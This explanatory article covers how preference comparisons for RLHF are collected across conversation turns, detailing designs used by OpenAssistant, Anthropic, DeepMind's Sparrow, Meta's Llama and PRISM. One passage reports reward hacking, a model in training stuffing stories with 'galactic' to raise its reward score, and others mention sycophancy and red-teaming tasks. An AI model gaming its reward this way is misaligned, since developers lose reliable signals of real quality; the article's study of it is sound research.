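# Ranking replies at every turn of a conversation and continuing from the preferred one

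## Comparing replies inside a conversation

Preference data record a person's choice of the best reply among two or more from an AI model. Developers use them to train chat models, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the comparisons train a second model to score replies and the chat model then learns to write replies that score well. Most chats run over several messages, so data collectors have to decide when people compare replies. People can compare them only at the end of the conversation, or at every turn, continuing each time from the reply they preferred.

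### How comparisons become a training signal

The method is older than today's chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip looked better. They used the answers to train a neural network, called a reward function, to score any behaviour, and then trained the robot or game player to raise its score. About an hour of human judgments was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward function by hand.

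Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a three-step recipe for language models. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a conversation and a reply into one number. Developers use comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one. The label is only relative, so the preferred reply may still be wrong.

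Most reward models rest on a formula for paired contests that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write h for everything said so far, A and B for two replies, and r(h, A) for the score of reply A. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A beats B, given h) = σ(r(h, A) − r(h, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring reply about a 73% chance, and a lead of two points about 88%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2022 report from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues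 equate one point of reward-model score with roughly 174 Elo points.

Training uses the formula to fit the scores to known choices. The penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r(h, preferred) − r(h, rejected)). If the preferred reply scores two points higher than the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.13 and training changes the scores little. If it scores two points lower, the penalty is about 2.13 and training pushes the scores towards the right order.

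The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to the score of every reply to one particular history changes no predicted choice. A comparison therefore shows how a reply ranks against other replies to the same history, but not against replies to a different one. This hardly matters for a single question and answer, but it matters a good deal in a conversation, because an early reply helps determine which history the conversation reaches next.

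RLHF is a smaller part of model training than it was in early 2023. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a shift to rewards that a program can check, such as unit tests for code. They argue that preference models are still useful where nobody can check the answer or write down everything that makes it good, as in counselling or fiction. When they trained a model to write stories with a preference model as the only reward, its reward kept rising while its score on an outside writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. This is reward hacking, in which the policy (the model in training) learns to produce features that raise its reward without making its output better.

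### Three designs on one dialogue

In an invented conversation, a user asks an assistant what to cook for six friends. The assistant could give a full menu built around roast lamb, or ask whether any of the guests have dietary restrictions. It gives the menu, and the user replies that two of the friends are vegetarian. The assistant could now replace the lamb with a mushroom lasagne, or keep the lamb and add a vegetable side dish. It offers the lasagne, and the user asks for a shopping list. The assistant could sort the list by supermarket aisle or write it as one long paragraph.

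A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply to it, so this conversation has three turns. The *history* of a reply is everything said before it, including the message it answers. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) write user messages as x and replies as y, so the history of the shopping list is (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃), which stands for the request for ideas, the menu, the news about the vegetarians, the lasagne and the request for a list. Alternative replies to the same history are *sibling replies*. The menu and the clarifying question are siblings, and so are the two shopping lists. The lasagne and the side dish are siblings only because both answer the message the user sent after the lamb menu. A *preference pair* is a history with two sibling replies, one marked as preferred.

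In a *final-turn comparison*, the conversation up to the request for a shopping list is fixed before any judge sees it. The judge reads it as background and compares the two lists. Only the lists receive a label, so the only labelled comparison comes after a long history, and nobody records whether the lamb menu was a good way to open. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used this design for more than 40,000 samples, asking annotators about the last assistant turn alone.

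In a *choose-and-continue design*, a person compares siblings at every turn, and the preferred one becomes part of the history. The user compares the menu with the clarifying question and picks the menu, then writes the message about the vegetarians, compares the lasagne with the side dish, and so on. All six replies the user sees get a label, and the comparisons cover three histories, each extending the one before. The user never answers the rejected question about dietary restrictions, so the data don't show how the conversation would have continued from it. Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted in this way. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes live conversations in which participants' scores for the opening replies decided which model continued.

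A *conversation tree* continues from several sibling replies. One contributor answers the lamb menu, and another answers the clarifying question, perhaps saying that two guests are vegetarian and there are only two hours to cook. Each of those messages gets its own set of sibling replies, which people rank. A path from the opening prompt down the tree is a *thread*, and every thread reads as a valid conversation. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) built trees like this with thousands of volunteers. People never compare replies on different branches directly, because their histories differ. Readers can see where the menu and the question each lead, but the rankings don't record which branch turned out better.

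The designs differ in how much text and judging they need. The counts below assume two siblings at each comparison and, for the tree, that contributors continue every reply through all three turns.

| Design | Histories with a comparison | Assistant replies needed | User messages needed | What settles the next history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-turn comparison | 1 | 4 | 3 | Fixed before the comparison |
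| Choose-and-continue | 3 | 6 | 3 | The person's choice |
| Full conversation tree | 7 | 14 | 7 | Contributors continue every sibling |

If each point in a conversation has k sibling replies and the conversation lasts d turns, a full tree has 1 + k + k² + … + k^(d−1) histories at which to compare replies. Two siblings over five turns already give 31. Because the number grows so quickly, most branches in a real tree have to be left unfinished.

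It's easy to mistake one design for another when looking at the finished data, because a pair that differs only in its last reply may come from the middle of a conversation that somebody judged from start to finish. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *MUSIC* that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of longer pairs that differ only in the last reply, and they cite Anthropic's data as an example. That description is right, even though Anthropic's crowdworkers chose a reply at every turn. Cutting the dinner conversation off after the second comparison gives a pair of two-turn conversations that differ only at the end, one with the lasagne and one with the side dish. This process, which Lambert calls *unrolling*, turns one conversation with several comparisons into several training examples.

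### What per-turn labels add, and what they cost

Whether comparing replies at every turn is worthwhile depends on what a model learns from the extra labels that it would not learn from a final-turn label, and on the effort needed to collect them.

The most obvious benefit of ranking replies at every turn is that early replies get judged too, and each conversation supplies several comparisons, typically about four in Anthropic's collection. Judging small pieces can also make better use of people's time. Christiano and colleagues, who asked people to compare short clips of behaviour, gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work in which people judged whole runs of a robot's behaviour, for less than ten times the human hours. They also found clips significantly more helpful than single moments, so the smallest pieces were not the best choice. These results come from robots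 and video games, where a second of film shows whether a movement works, whereas it can take several turns to tell whether a chat reply was good.

The main objection to per-turn labels is that the quality of a reply depends on what comes after it. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue that judging intermediate replies can therefore introduce "destructive biases". In their example, answering a user directly is usually right, but a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well may do better to ask, and a rater cannot know which is better without seeing how the user responds. Similarly, in the dinner conversation, the lamb menu looks like the more helpful reply at turn one, and the user's next message shows that it was the wrong menu only after the rater has labeled the reply. Lang and colleagues would have people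 compare complete conversations.

The objection is strong for clarifying questions and anything else that helps later. It is weaker for a false statement, a rude tone or an ignored instruction, which a reader can see immediately. A verdict on the whole conversation also doesn't identify which reply caused the problem. If a user dislikes the dinner conversation, the fault could lie with the lamb, the lasagne or the layout of the shopping list. Some datasets include both kinds of judgment. For *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, annotators scored and compared the replies at each turn and also rated the helpfulness of the whole conversation.

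Some experimental evidence suggests that reward models benefit from training on more than pairs that differ only in the last reply. Li and colleagues trained one reward model on about 73,000 such pairs and another on the same pairs plus 31,000 synthetic ones, in which one conversation was worse than the other over several turns. Each reward model then picked the best of several candidate replies at every turn of new three-turn conversations. An AI judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, preferred the conversations guided by the second model. Gemini had also written the synthetic conversations, so some of the advantage may come from matching its preferences. The experiment added comparisons between whole stretches of conversation and did not test whether human labels at each turn would have the same effect.

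Each extra comparison needs at least one more reply, a person to read it and, in a live chat, a running model that answers while the person waits. Because people stop partway, fewer conversations reach the fourth turn than the second, so comparisons are scarcer at the depth where long histories would be most informative, a pattern called *depth attrition*. Lambert points out that in a live chat, the person who writes the messages also has to judge the replies, because waiting for someone else to judge them would hold up the conversation. He credits the researcher John Schulman with prompting the question of whether different people should do these two jobs, since someone judging answers to their own messages may reward sycophancy, replies that flatter or agree with them.

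## How OpenAssistant grew and ranked its conversation trees

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, divided the work on every conversation tree into single tasks on its website. One volunteer could ask a question, two others could answer it, and three more could rank the answers, so nobody had to complete a whole conversation.

LAION, the non-profit that hosted the project's code, says in its *Introduction to Open Assistant for developers* that a model would first be trained to imitate the written replies in the trees, and a reward model would then be trained on the rankings.

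### One task at a time

Volunteers built OpenAssistant's conversation trees one task at a time, a method Kilcher and colleagues call single-step collection. A volunteer chose a type of task or let the site pick one at random, with weights that depended on what the trees needed at that moment. The tasks were writing opening prompts, replying as the assistant, replying as the user (whom the project calls the "prompter"), labelling messages and ranking replies. Someone who took a reply task read the thread so far and added one message. Their next task could be in a tree on a different topic.

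OpenAssistant worked this way mainly because volunteers tend to stop contributing. A live chat ends when a participant leaves, but in OpenAssistant anyone else could write the next message, so every completed task was useful even if the person who did it never came back. Volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks.

A drawback is that the "user" in a thread is often several people. Someone who wrote the second user message without having asked the first question had to imagine, from that question and its answer, what the asker might want next. Kilcher and colleagues wanted variety in these follow-ups and set no strict quality standard for them. A follow-up could ask for clarification, change the original request, or take the conversation in a new direction. These messages make plausible conversations, but they are weak evidence of whether the previous answer satisfied the person who asked.

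Replying as the assistant was the most demanding task and often required research, so the site awarded more points for it than for writing a prompt. The points counted towards public leaderboards. Writers earned some of these points only if other volunteers later accepted the reply as genuine and ranked it highly, which gave writers a reason to write what rankers would like. A progress bar under the text box encouraged longer answers. A few very active volunteers contributed a large share of the messages, and Kilcher and colleagues warn that this may bias the data.

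### From the prompt lottery to a finished tree

The description published with OpenAssistant's first release (2023) includes an example tree that opens with the question "Why can't we divide by 0?" Two assistant replies answer it. After the second, a user complains that mathematics is confusing and brings up irrational numbers, which another assistant reply explains. Trees like this passed through several stages.

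OpenAssistant's volunteers enjoyed writing prompts and wrote far more than others could answer. The site therefore put new prompts into a pool, drew from it at random to start conversation trees, and kept only a fixed number of trees in progress at a time. Under the project's published settings, the site stopped asking for new prompts in a language once 1,000 were waiting in that language.

Three volunteers reviewed each prompt that won a place, marking whether it was spam, whether it broke the guidelines, and how good it was. This check mattered more than any later one because dozens of further tasks might depend on the prompt. If the reviewers judged it unsuitable, the site aborted the tree. The acceptance threshold in the settings is 0.6, which two approvals out of three would meet if the score is the share of reviewers who approve.

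The tree then entered its growing state. The site invited volunteers to answer the question about division by zero, favouring messages with few replies when it chose which to offer them. Three people reviewed each new reply in the same way as the prompt. The site automatically deleted any reply with more than four red flags, and it halted the whole tree if more than 25 people declined to reply to one of its messages. Human moderators could also halt a tree.

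A volunteer with a ranking task saw the conversation up to a user message, with at least two replies below it, and dragged the replies into order from best to worst. The instructions, in LAION's *Ranking assistant replies*, gave priority to doing what the user asked and avoiding factual errors unless the user wanted them. Under the project's guidelines, a reply admitting ignorance belongs below a correct answer and above a wrong one. The guidelines also tell rankers to ignore length and their own beliefs, and to rank replies lower if they lack necessary warnings. If every reply was wrong, the volunteer could mark them all as factually incorrect while still ranking them.

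Once a tree had all its messages and rankings and had passed moderation, the project could export it.

### Nine messages, three comparisons

Kilcher and colleagues published the settings in force when they wrote their paper and noted that these varied during the collection. A message could have at most two replies, and each assistant reply was to receive one user follow-up. A tree could be at most five levels deep, with a target of nine messages. Every message needed three reviews, and every set of sibling replies needed three rankings.

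These numbers fit together neatly. If volunteers fill a tree evenly, it reaches nine messages just as the second round of assistant replies is complete:

| Stage of the tree | New messages | Total so far | New sibling sets to rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening prompt | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First assistant replies | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| User follow-ups, one for each reply | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Second assistant replies, two for each follow-up | 4 | 9 | 2 |

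In the example tree, the first sibling set would be the two explanations of why division by zero fails. The second would be two answers to a volunteer's question after the first explanation, and the third would be two answers to the remark about irrational numbers.

Each sibling set requires a user message and two replies to it, so nine messages give three comparisons as long as every user message gets both replies. The even tree has one comparison at the first turn and two at the second, so it provides no comparisons of third-turn replies.

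The size target keeps most trees shallow. An even tree has nine messages once it has filled four levels, so the site would normally stop it before it reached the depth limit. The project had at first imagined bushier trees. OpenAssistant's *Data Collection MVP*, a set of design slides from 4 January, includes a sketch of one with a prompt, two replies, four follow-ups and five further replies. This tree has 12 messages but goes no deeper than the nine-message tree, because it uses extra messages for alternative follow-ups. These add variety on the user's side but take up space that could have gone to another pair of assistant replies.

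### Whether ranking steered the growth of a tree

If volunteers had ranked the two explanations of division by zero before anyone wrote a follow-up, the site could have continued only from the preferred one. That would have made OpenAssistant a choose-and-continue design with several people choosing. The paper contains two descriptions that seem to disagree about whether the ranking came first.

The settings published with the OpenAssistant paper imply that trees stopped growing before people ranked their replies, because they mention a separate ranking state and a backlog of trees waiting to enter it. When another tree finished, the site could move one from the backlog into ranking, especially if a language was running short of ranking tasks. Read literally, the main text describes ranking during growth instead. Kilcher and colleagues write there that the site continuously issues tasks for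 replies, labels and rankings during the growing state.

The main text probably simplifies the process. It names five states for a tree, while LAION's *Get Message Tree State*, the technical documentation for the site's database, lists ten. The ten include ranking, a ranking backlog, and separate states for trees that are ready for scoring, are ready for export, or have failed scoring. The main text appears to group many of these under "growing" and "end". Ranking comes right after growing in LAION's list, but the list's order is poor evidence by itself of the order of events, since the prompt lottery is listed last and happened first.

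Two other documents support the same reading. LAION's developer guide describes people writing the conversations in one step and ranking the answers in the next. OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* lists 3,102 trees in the growing state and only 20 in the ranking state when collection ended in November 2023. A tree has one state at a time, so the software treated growing and ranking as distinct stages.

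Ranking therefore almost certainly came after the trees had grown and had no influence on which replies volunteers continued. The first weeks of the project are less certain, because the settings changed and none of these documents dates the introduction of the ranking state. Even if volunteers ranked some replies early, the published target was one follow-up for every assistant reply, regardless of rank. In the even nine-message tree, both of the first replies receive a follow-up, including the lower-ranked one. Summaries that describe OpenAssistant as continuing from the best reply are wrong.

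Quality had some effect on how the trees grew. Reviews removed spam and rule-breaking replies, and volunteers could skip a reply task if they didn't want to continue a thread. These filters weren't designed to choose between two acceptable replies, so the worse one could still become part of the history for later messages.

### Merging rankings that disagree

Three volunteers rank each sibling set, and they will not always agree. Kilcher and colleagues combine their rankings into a single order with a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman devised for elections. It works in four steps:

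1. For every pair of replies, count how many rankers put each one above the other.
2. Sort the results of these contests from the most one-sided to the closest.
3. Accept the results one at a time in that order, skipping any that would contradict the ones already accepted.
4. Read the final order from the accepted results. The reply that loses to no other comes first, then the reply that loses to none of those remaining, and so on.

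The third step matters because majorities can run in a circle. Suppose that seven people rank three replies, A, B and C. Three of them choose the order A, B, C, two choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. The counts are:

- A beats B by 5 votes to 2.
- B beats C by 5 votes to 2.
- C beats A by 4 votes to 3.

Most of the rankers prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, so no order can satisfy all three majorities. Ranked pairs first accepts the two 5 to 2 results, which put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. The narrowest majority, 4 to 3 for C over A, contradicts this, so the method skips it. The final order is A, B, C.

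This works less well with exactly three rankers and three replies, because a circle can then arise only when all three majorities are 2 to 1. None is weaker than the others, so the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties. The published settings avoid this by allowing at most two replies to a message.

When there are only two sibling replies, the procedure reduces to a majority vote, because there is only one pair to compare and its result can't contradict any other. If two of three volunteers prefer the second explanation of division by zero, that explanation ranks first. A tie is impossible when three volunteers each rank both replies.

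The data record the result as a rank, with 0 for the most preferred reply (OpenAssistant, 2023). In a set of two, the other reply has rank 1. The release does not include the individual rankings behind these numbers, so a 2 to 1 split looks the same as a unanimous vote.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much disagreement this could hide. Suppose that one of two replies is better, and that each ranker independently has a 70% chance of preferring it. The majority of three will then favour the better reply about 78% of the time, a modest improvement on a single ranker, but all three will agree only 37% of the time. Under these assumptions, nearly two-thirds of the published orders would come from split votes, and a developer training a reward model could not tell which ones. The real share is unknown, and it would be lower where one reply was obviously bad.

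### What the releases contain

The first release covers messages up to 12 April 2023. Kilcher and colleagues count 161,443 messages in 66,497 trees and 35 languages. Of these messages, 8,576 are synthetic, and more than 13,500 volunteers wrote the rest. Volunteers also gave 461,292 ratings of individual messages for qualities such as creativity, humour and rudeness. Unlike the rankings, these ratings don't compare a reply with its siblings.

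Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 (78%) contain only an opening prompt that was still waiting in the lottery, so the total overstates how much conversation there is. Only 10,968 trees were complete, meaning they had their full number of messages and had been through moderation. These hold 92,365 messages, an average of 8.4 each, close to the target of nine. The other 3,370 trees were between these two stages or had stopped early.

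The ratio of assistant to user messages also fits the nine-message plan. The release has 69,614 assistant messages and 91,829 user messages, but the user count includes the prompts in the lottery. Without those prompts, about 39,700 user messages remain, or roughly seven assistant messages for every four user messages. The even nine-message tree has six assistant messages and three user messages, a ratio of two to one.

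For training, most developers would use a smaller file of finished trees, with spam and deleted messages removed. By OpenAssistant's count, this file has 10,364 trees and 88,838 messages, slightly below the totals in the paper. English and Spanish make up about 71% of all messages in the full collection, partly because well-known figures in the Spanish machine-learning community had publicised the project. Thirteen languages have more than 1,000 messages each, but some others have very few, such as Slovak with 19.

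The second release, OASST2, extends the collection to 5 November 2023:

| | First release, April 2023 | OASST2, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All trees | 66,497 | 70,642 |
| All messages | 161,443 | 208,584 |
| Trees with only a prompt, waiting in the lottery | 52,159 | 44,550 |
| Finished trees in the training file | 10,364 | 13,854 |
| Messages in those finished trees | 88,838 | 135,174 |

In these seven months the project added 3,490 finished trees, increasing the total by about a third, while the number of messages in finished trees rose by half. If the trees from the first release changed little, the new ones must average more than 12 messages, well above the published target of nine. The project therefore probably let later trees grow larger, and the target of nine is best read as the plan when Kilcher and colleagues wrote their paper. A developer who needs to know how many sibling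 sets a tree has or how deep they are has to work it out from the data.

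## How live chats continue from the chosen reply

OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote both sides of a conversation, so a thread could wait days for its next message. In a live chat, a model writes the replies while one person waits, and that person's choice decides what the model sees next. Published accounts of these chats usually describe the choice carefully but cover the next step only briefly, so for several well-known datasets, readers have to work out which reply the conversation continued from.

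### Two replies and one writer

Anthropic's 2022 interface worked like an ordinary chat with an extra step. Bai and colleagues describe a loop that repeats several times in each conversation:

1. The worker writes a message, asking for help with anything that involves only text.
2. The interface shows two replies, which may come from the same model or from two.
3. The worker picks the more helpful and honest reply, and can mark how strong the preference is.
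4. The conversation proceeds from the picked reply, and the worker writes the next message.

Workers on a separate red-teaming task, who tried to provoke bad behaviour, picked the more harmful reply and went on from that one.

Anthropic also used the interface to compare two models at a time, with each model supplying one reply at every turn. The conversation continues only from the chosen reply, so a model often has to continue a conversation that the other model partly wrote. A win at the third turn therefore shows which model better continues a mixed conversation, but not how either would have done in a conversation of its own.

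Anthropic left out of the data every comparison in which the worker had marked the weakest available preference, and weighted the rest equally. The worker must still have continued the conversation from one of the two replies, so some histories in the data presumably contain a reply that was barely preferred, with no record of the alternative.

Roughly 20 prolific workers wrote the messages and chose the replies for about 80% of the early data. Anthropic decided whom to keep by reading their messages for sophistication and variety, and did not check whether they picked the right replies. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who write well also judge well. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Bai and colleagues suspect that this sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also did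 worse on it than on the rest of the data. Even so, a different judge would often have continued the conversation from the other reply. One worker's pick was final here, whereas OpenAssistant had three people rank each set of sibling replies.

### What Anthropic's public files keep

The public files almost certainly store these choices already unrolled, with one entry for each turn. Bai and colleagues count about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons, at roughly four to a conversation, so the helpfulness data must come from around 30,000 conversations. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, lists 122,387 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 43,966 from its harmlessness data among the open datasets that Meta used to train its reward models. Those figures are close to Anthropic's counts of comparisons and about four times too large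 to be counts of conversations.

A developer can still link the turns of one conversation without a conversation number, because the reply a worker picked reappears in the next history. Suppose one entry holds the request for dinner ideas, with the lamb menu preferred to the clarifying question. If another entry's history starts with the same request and lamb menu, followed by a message about vegetarians, the two entries almost certainly come from the same conversation. This also works when weak preferences leave gaps, since the history at turn three still contains everything from turns one and two.

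The same search can test whether the data follow the procedure that Bai and colleagues describe. In the helpfulness files, a rejected reply should almost never appear in a later history. In the red-teaming files, the more harmful reply should be the one that appears. Two workers who opened with the same short greeting and received the same answer could produce a false match, but false matches should be rare for longer exchanges.

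Text matching can rebuild a single conversation, but it can't show which worker chose the replies. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, list Anthropic's data as coming from 115 people, with no breakdown by person. A developer therefore can't tell which conversations the same worker held, or whether that worker kept steering them the same way.

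### Choosing the user's messages as well

Later in 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues) described how Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained Sparrow, an assistant that answers questions and can search the web. Raters saw an unfinished dialogue and several possible next statements, each from a different sample or a different model. They picked the best, and the dialogue continued from it. The model also generated candidate messages for the user's turns, and raters picked among those in the same way, so they typed nothing themselves.

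DeepMind set up Sparrow so that one model can play both parts. It started from a language model, Chinchilla 70B, with a handwritten prompt that showed a good conversation between a "User" and an "Agent". To produce the next line, the software gives the model this prompt, the dialogue so far and the next speaker's name. If the name is "User", the model writes a question.

In the dinner conversation, a Sparrow rater would first pick between the lamb menu and the question about dietary restrictions. The rater would then pick between possible follow-ups, perhaps one about vegetarian guests and one about how long lamb takes to roast. This gives the rater about twice as many chances to steer the conversation, without having to write anything. But the rater can only choose among messages the model has generated. If none of them mentions a vegetarian, the conversation won't show that the lamb menu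 was a poor choice, whereas an Anthropic worker with vegetarian friends would have typed that follow-up themselves.

When a Sparrow reply drew on a web search, the interface also showed the rater the supporting excerpt beside it, and the rater gave extra feedback on that reply. This let raters check a claim without doing their own research, which matters because a false statement in the chosen reply becomes part of the conversation history. In its evaluations, DeepMind compared Sparrow's reply with two others, one from a baseline that always searched and one from a baseline that never did.

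DeepMind used a separate task for attempts to trick the model. Participants wrote their own messages and were told to make the model break one particular rule, such as a ban on financial advice. They then judged whether it had. They didn't compare replies, so these conversations did not continue from a preferred one. Glaese and colleagues point out that two other chat projects of the period, Google's LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot 3, scored replies one at a time and collected no comparisons. Choosing a reply and continuing from it is therefore only one form of judging every turn.

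### What Meta describes, and where the description stops

Meta's annotators for Llama 2 wrote a prompt, had to choose between two replies, and then graded their preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The replies came from two variants of the model, and Meta also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Meta collected these judgments in weekly batches and used newer versions of the model to generate the replies as it trained them.

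On Meta's helpfulness test set, its helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's pick 80.7% of the time when the annotator had rated the reply significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time, barely above chance, when the rating was "negligibly better / unsure". This supports Anthropic's decision to drop its weakest comparisons. It also suggests that when an annotator gives this lowest rating, the pick and any conversation history built on it are close to arbitrary.

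In safety conversations, an annotator who can only pick one of two replies may have no safe way to continue. Meta's annotators recorded whether each reply was safe, and both were unsafe in 35% of the safety comparisons. Meta also excluded any example in which the annotator preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, reasoning that people would prefer the safer reply. If the conversation continued after such a pick, its history would include a choice that Meta had discarded.

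*Llama 2* does not specify, in its account of data collection, which reply the conversation continued from. Meta's comparisons come from conversations averaging 3.9 turns, against 3.0 for Anthropic's, and the two replies in each pair share the same previous dialogue. Both facts are consistent with a live chat that continues from the preferred reply, but they are equally consistent with any other design that uses a shared history. Meta did continue from the best reply at every turn as one way of gathering multi-turn prompts for evaluation, so it is reasonable to guess that it collected the training data the same way.

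*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar process, except that annotators could also edit the reply they preferred after choosing it. Over six rounds, Meta deployed several models at a time and took two replies to each prompt, each from a different model. It had trained these models on different mixes of data, so one might be stronger at code than another. Annotators again graded their preference on four levels. Where they edited the preferred reply, the data contains three ranked replies, with the edited version first, the original choice second and the rejected reply last.

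When both replies are bad, such as two unsafe answers or two menus full of lamb, an annotator could solve the problem by editing the better one before going on. This helps the rest of the conversation only if the edited version enters the history, and Meta doesn't specify whether it does in its description of the procedure. If it does, the models have to continue from a message that no model wrote. If the original enters instead, the annotator has to write a follow-up to a reply they have just marked as needing improvement.

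### PRISM chooses a model first

PRISM separates the choice of a model from the choice of a reply. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, surveyed them about their backgrounds and values, and then had them talk with language models about topics they chose. Of the 1,500, 1,396 had at least one conversation. Data collection ran from 22 November to 22 December 2023.

A participant began by choosing a type of conversation: unguided, about their own values, or about something on which people in their community disagree. The researchers asked for two of each type. The participant then wrote an opening message, and up to four models from a pool of 21 answered it. The interface showed only complete replies and left out any model that failed or took more than 30 seconds. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a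 score from 1 to 100 without displaying the number.

The model with the highest score then stayed for the rest of the conversation, and the software broke ties at random. If a participant scores four replies to the dinner question at 74, 73, 50 and 31, the first model continues and the other three drop out. The participant couldn't see any numbers and could hardly have placed the slider to within one point on purpose, so the choice of model is partly chance. Kirk and colleagues accept that the slider adds some noise to each person's ratings. They preferred it to a simple choice because it also records how much better one reply seemed, and because anyone can turn scores into a ranking but not a ranking into scores.

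From the second turn on, both replies came from the winning model, sampled with enough randomness to make them differ, so they are more alike than the replies in the first turn. Participants scored the two replies on the same slider and wrote their next message. The software required at least two turns, and the instructions asked people to vary the length of their conversations between two and ten turns. The upper limit was not enforced, and the longest conversation in the data has 22 turns.

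In PRISM, participants scored different models on the same history only at the opening turn, though the dataset is often summarised as one in which many models compete throughout a conversation. It has 8,011 conversations, 27,172 turns and 68,371 scored replies, so opening turns make up 29% of all turns. If every later turn had two replies, opening turns would account for about 30,000 scores, which is 3.75 per opening message and about 44% of the total.

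The questions after each conversation also focused on the first turn. Participants rated their reasons for picking the winning reply, for example that it was factual or reflected their values, but the instructions limited them to their first message and the replies to it. They could comment on the whole conversation in their own words, but no structured question covered why they preferred one reply at the second turn or later.

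### Which of the two samples enters the history

After PRISM has selected a model, it must determine which of the model's two replies to show it at the next turn. The higher-scoring reply is the obvious candidate. PRISM's data include an "if_chosen" column that marks the highest-scoring reply at each turn, with ties broken at random. The opening turn also goes by highest score, so a participant would expect later turns to do the same.

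The column is weaker evidence than its name suggests. Kirk and colleagues classify it as "constructed" because they derived it from the scores, not from a log of what the software sent to the model. Where two replies tied, they filled the column with a random draw, which may not be the draw that decided which reply the conversation continued from.

The column also marks 27,437 replies as chosen across 27,172 turns, an excess of 265 (about 1% of the turns), so some turns must have more than one marked reply. A rule that picks one reply at random in a tie should have prevented this.

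Where the scores in PRISM differ, the chat almost certainly continued from the higher-scoring reply. Ties and turns with several marked replies are uncertain, and a developer rebuilding histories can leave them out. Sometimes the next message resolves the uncertainty. For example, if only one of two tied replies recommends a mushroom lasagne and the participant then asks how long the lasagne needs in the oven, the history must contain that reply.

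Turns are easier to link in PRISM than in Anthropic's data because every conversation, turn and reply has its own identifier. Every reply is also labelled with the pseudonymous number of the person who scored it. The files number the opening turn 0, while the paper counts it as the first.

### Many people starting from the same replies

A weakness of live chat is that each comparison usually gets only one judge, because people who write their own messages soon have histories that nobody else shares. PRISM contains only 40 cases in which two or more participants scored identical replies to identical prompts, all by coincidence.

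Comparing replies only at the final turn avoids the problem, because any number of people can judge replies to the same fixed history. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators judge each pair independently and write a sentence or two explaining their choice.

Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, combines the two approaches. Zhang and colleagues collected it in two waves in 2025 from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each annotator chose a favourite from four replies, wrote another message and chose again, for two to four turns. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated all the replies. The researchers told annotators to rely on their own opinions and not to guess what the company might value.

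Annotators wrote every message after the first. They also wrote the first message in 27,961 of the 90,256 conversations. The other 62,295, about 69%, opened with a prompt that Meta had prepared. Zhang and colleagues generated 1,146 such prompts in English, and translators turned them into the other languages. Annotators started with prepared prompts and moved on to their own.

A prepared opening lets many people judge the same four replies. Zhang and colleagues count 2,582 prompts for which at least ten annotators judged replies, or at least about 25,800 conversations if each person used a given prompt once. The conversations that share an opening resemble a conversation tree. In the dinner example, some annotators would prefer the lamb menu and others the clarifying question, and each would continue from the reply they preferred.

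A reply here gets a follow-up only if an annotator preferred it, unlike in OpenAssistant's trees, and a popular reply gets many. If nine of ten annotators choose the lamb menu, the data will contain nine different continuations of it and perhaps one of the question. Annotators judge the same replies only in the first turn, because each then writes a different message and receives different replies.

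Prepared prompts share a weakness of OpenAssistant's follow-ups, because the person who writes the next message didn't ask the opening question. Meta's instructions required all messages in a conversation to relate to each other, which keeps the thread coherent but doesn't give the writer a real need for the answer. When annotators opened the conversation themselves, the person choosing the reply was also the person who wanted the answer. The files mark which conversations began with prepared prompts and which the annotators opened themselves.

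Each row of the data holds a whole conversation, so the turns don't have to be pieced together by matching text. Columns hold the first message, its four replies and the letter of the preferred one, then the same for each later turn. Zhang and colleagues do not state explicitly, when describing the collection, that the model sees the preferred reply at the next turn. That is the natural reading, since annotators pick a reply and then write the next message, but the columns record which reply was preferred, not the text the model received.

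### The procedures compared

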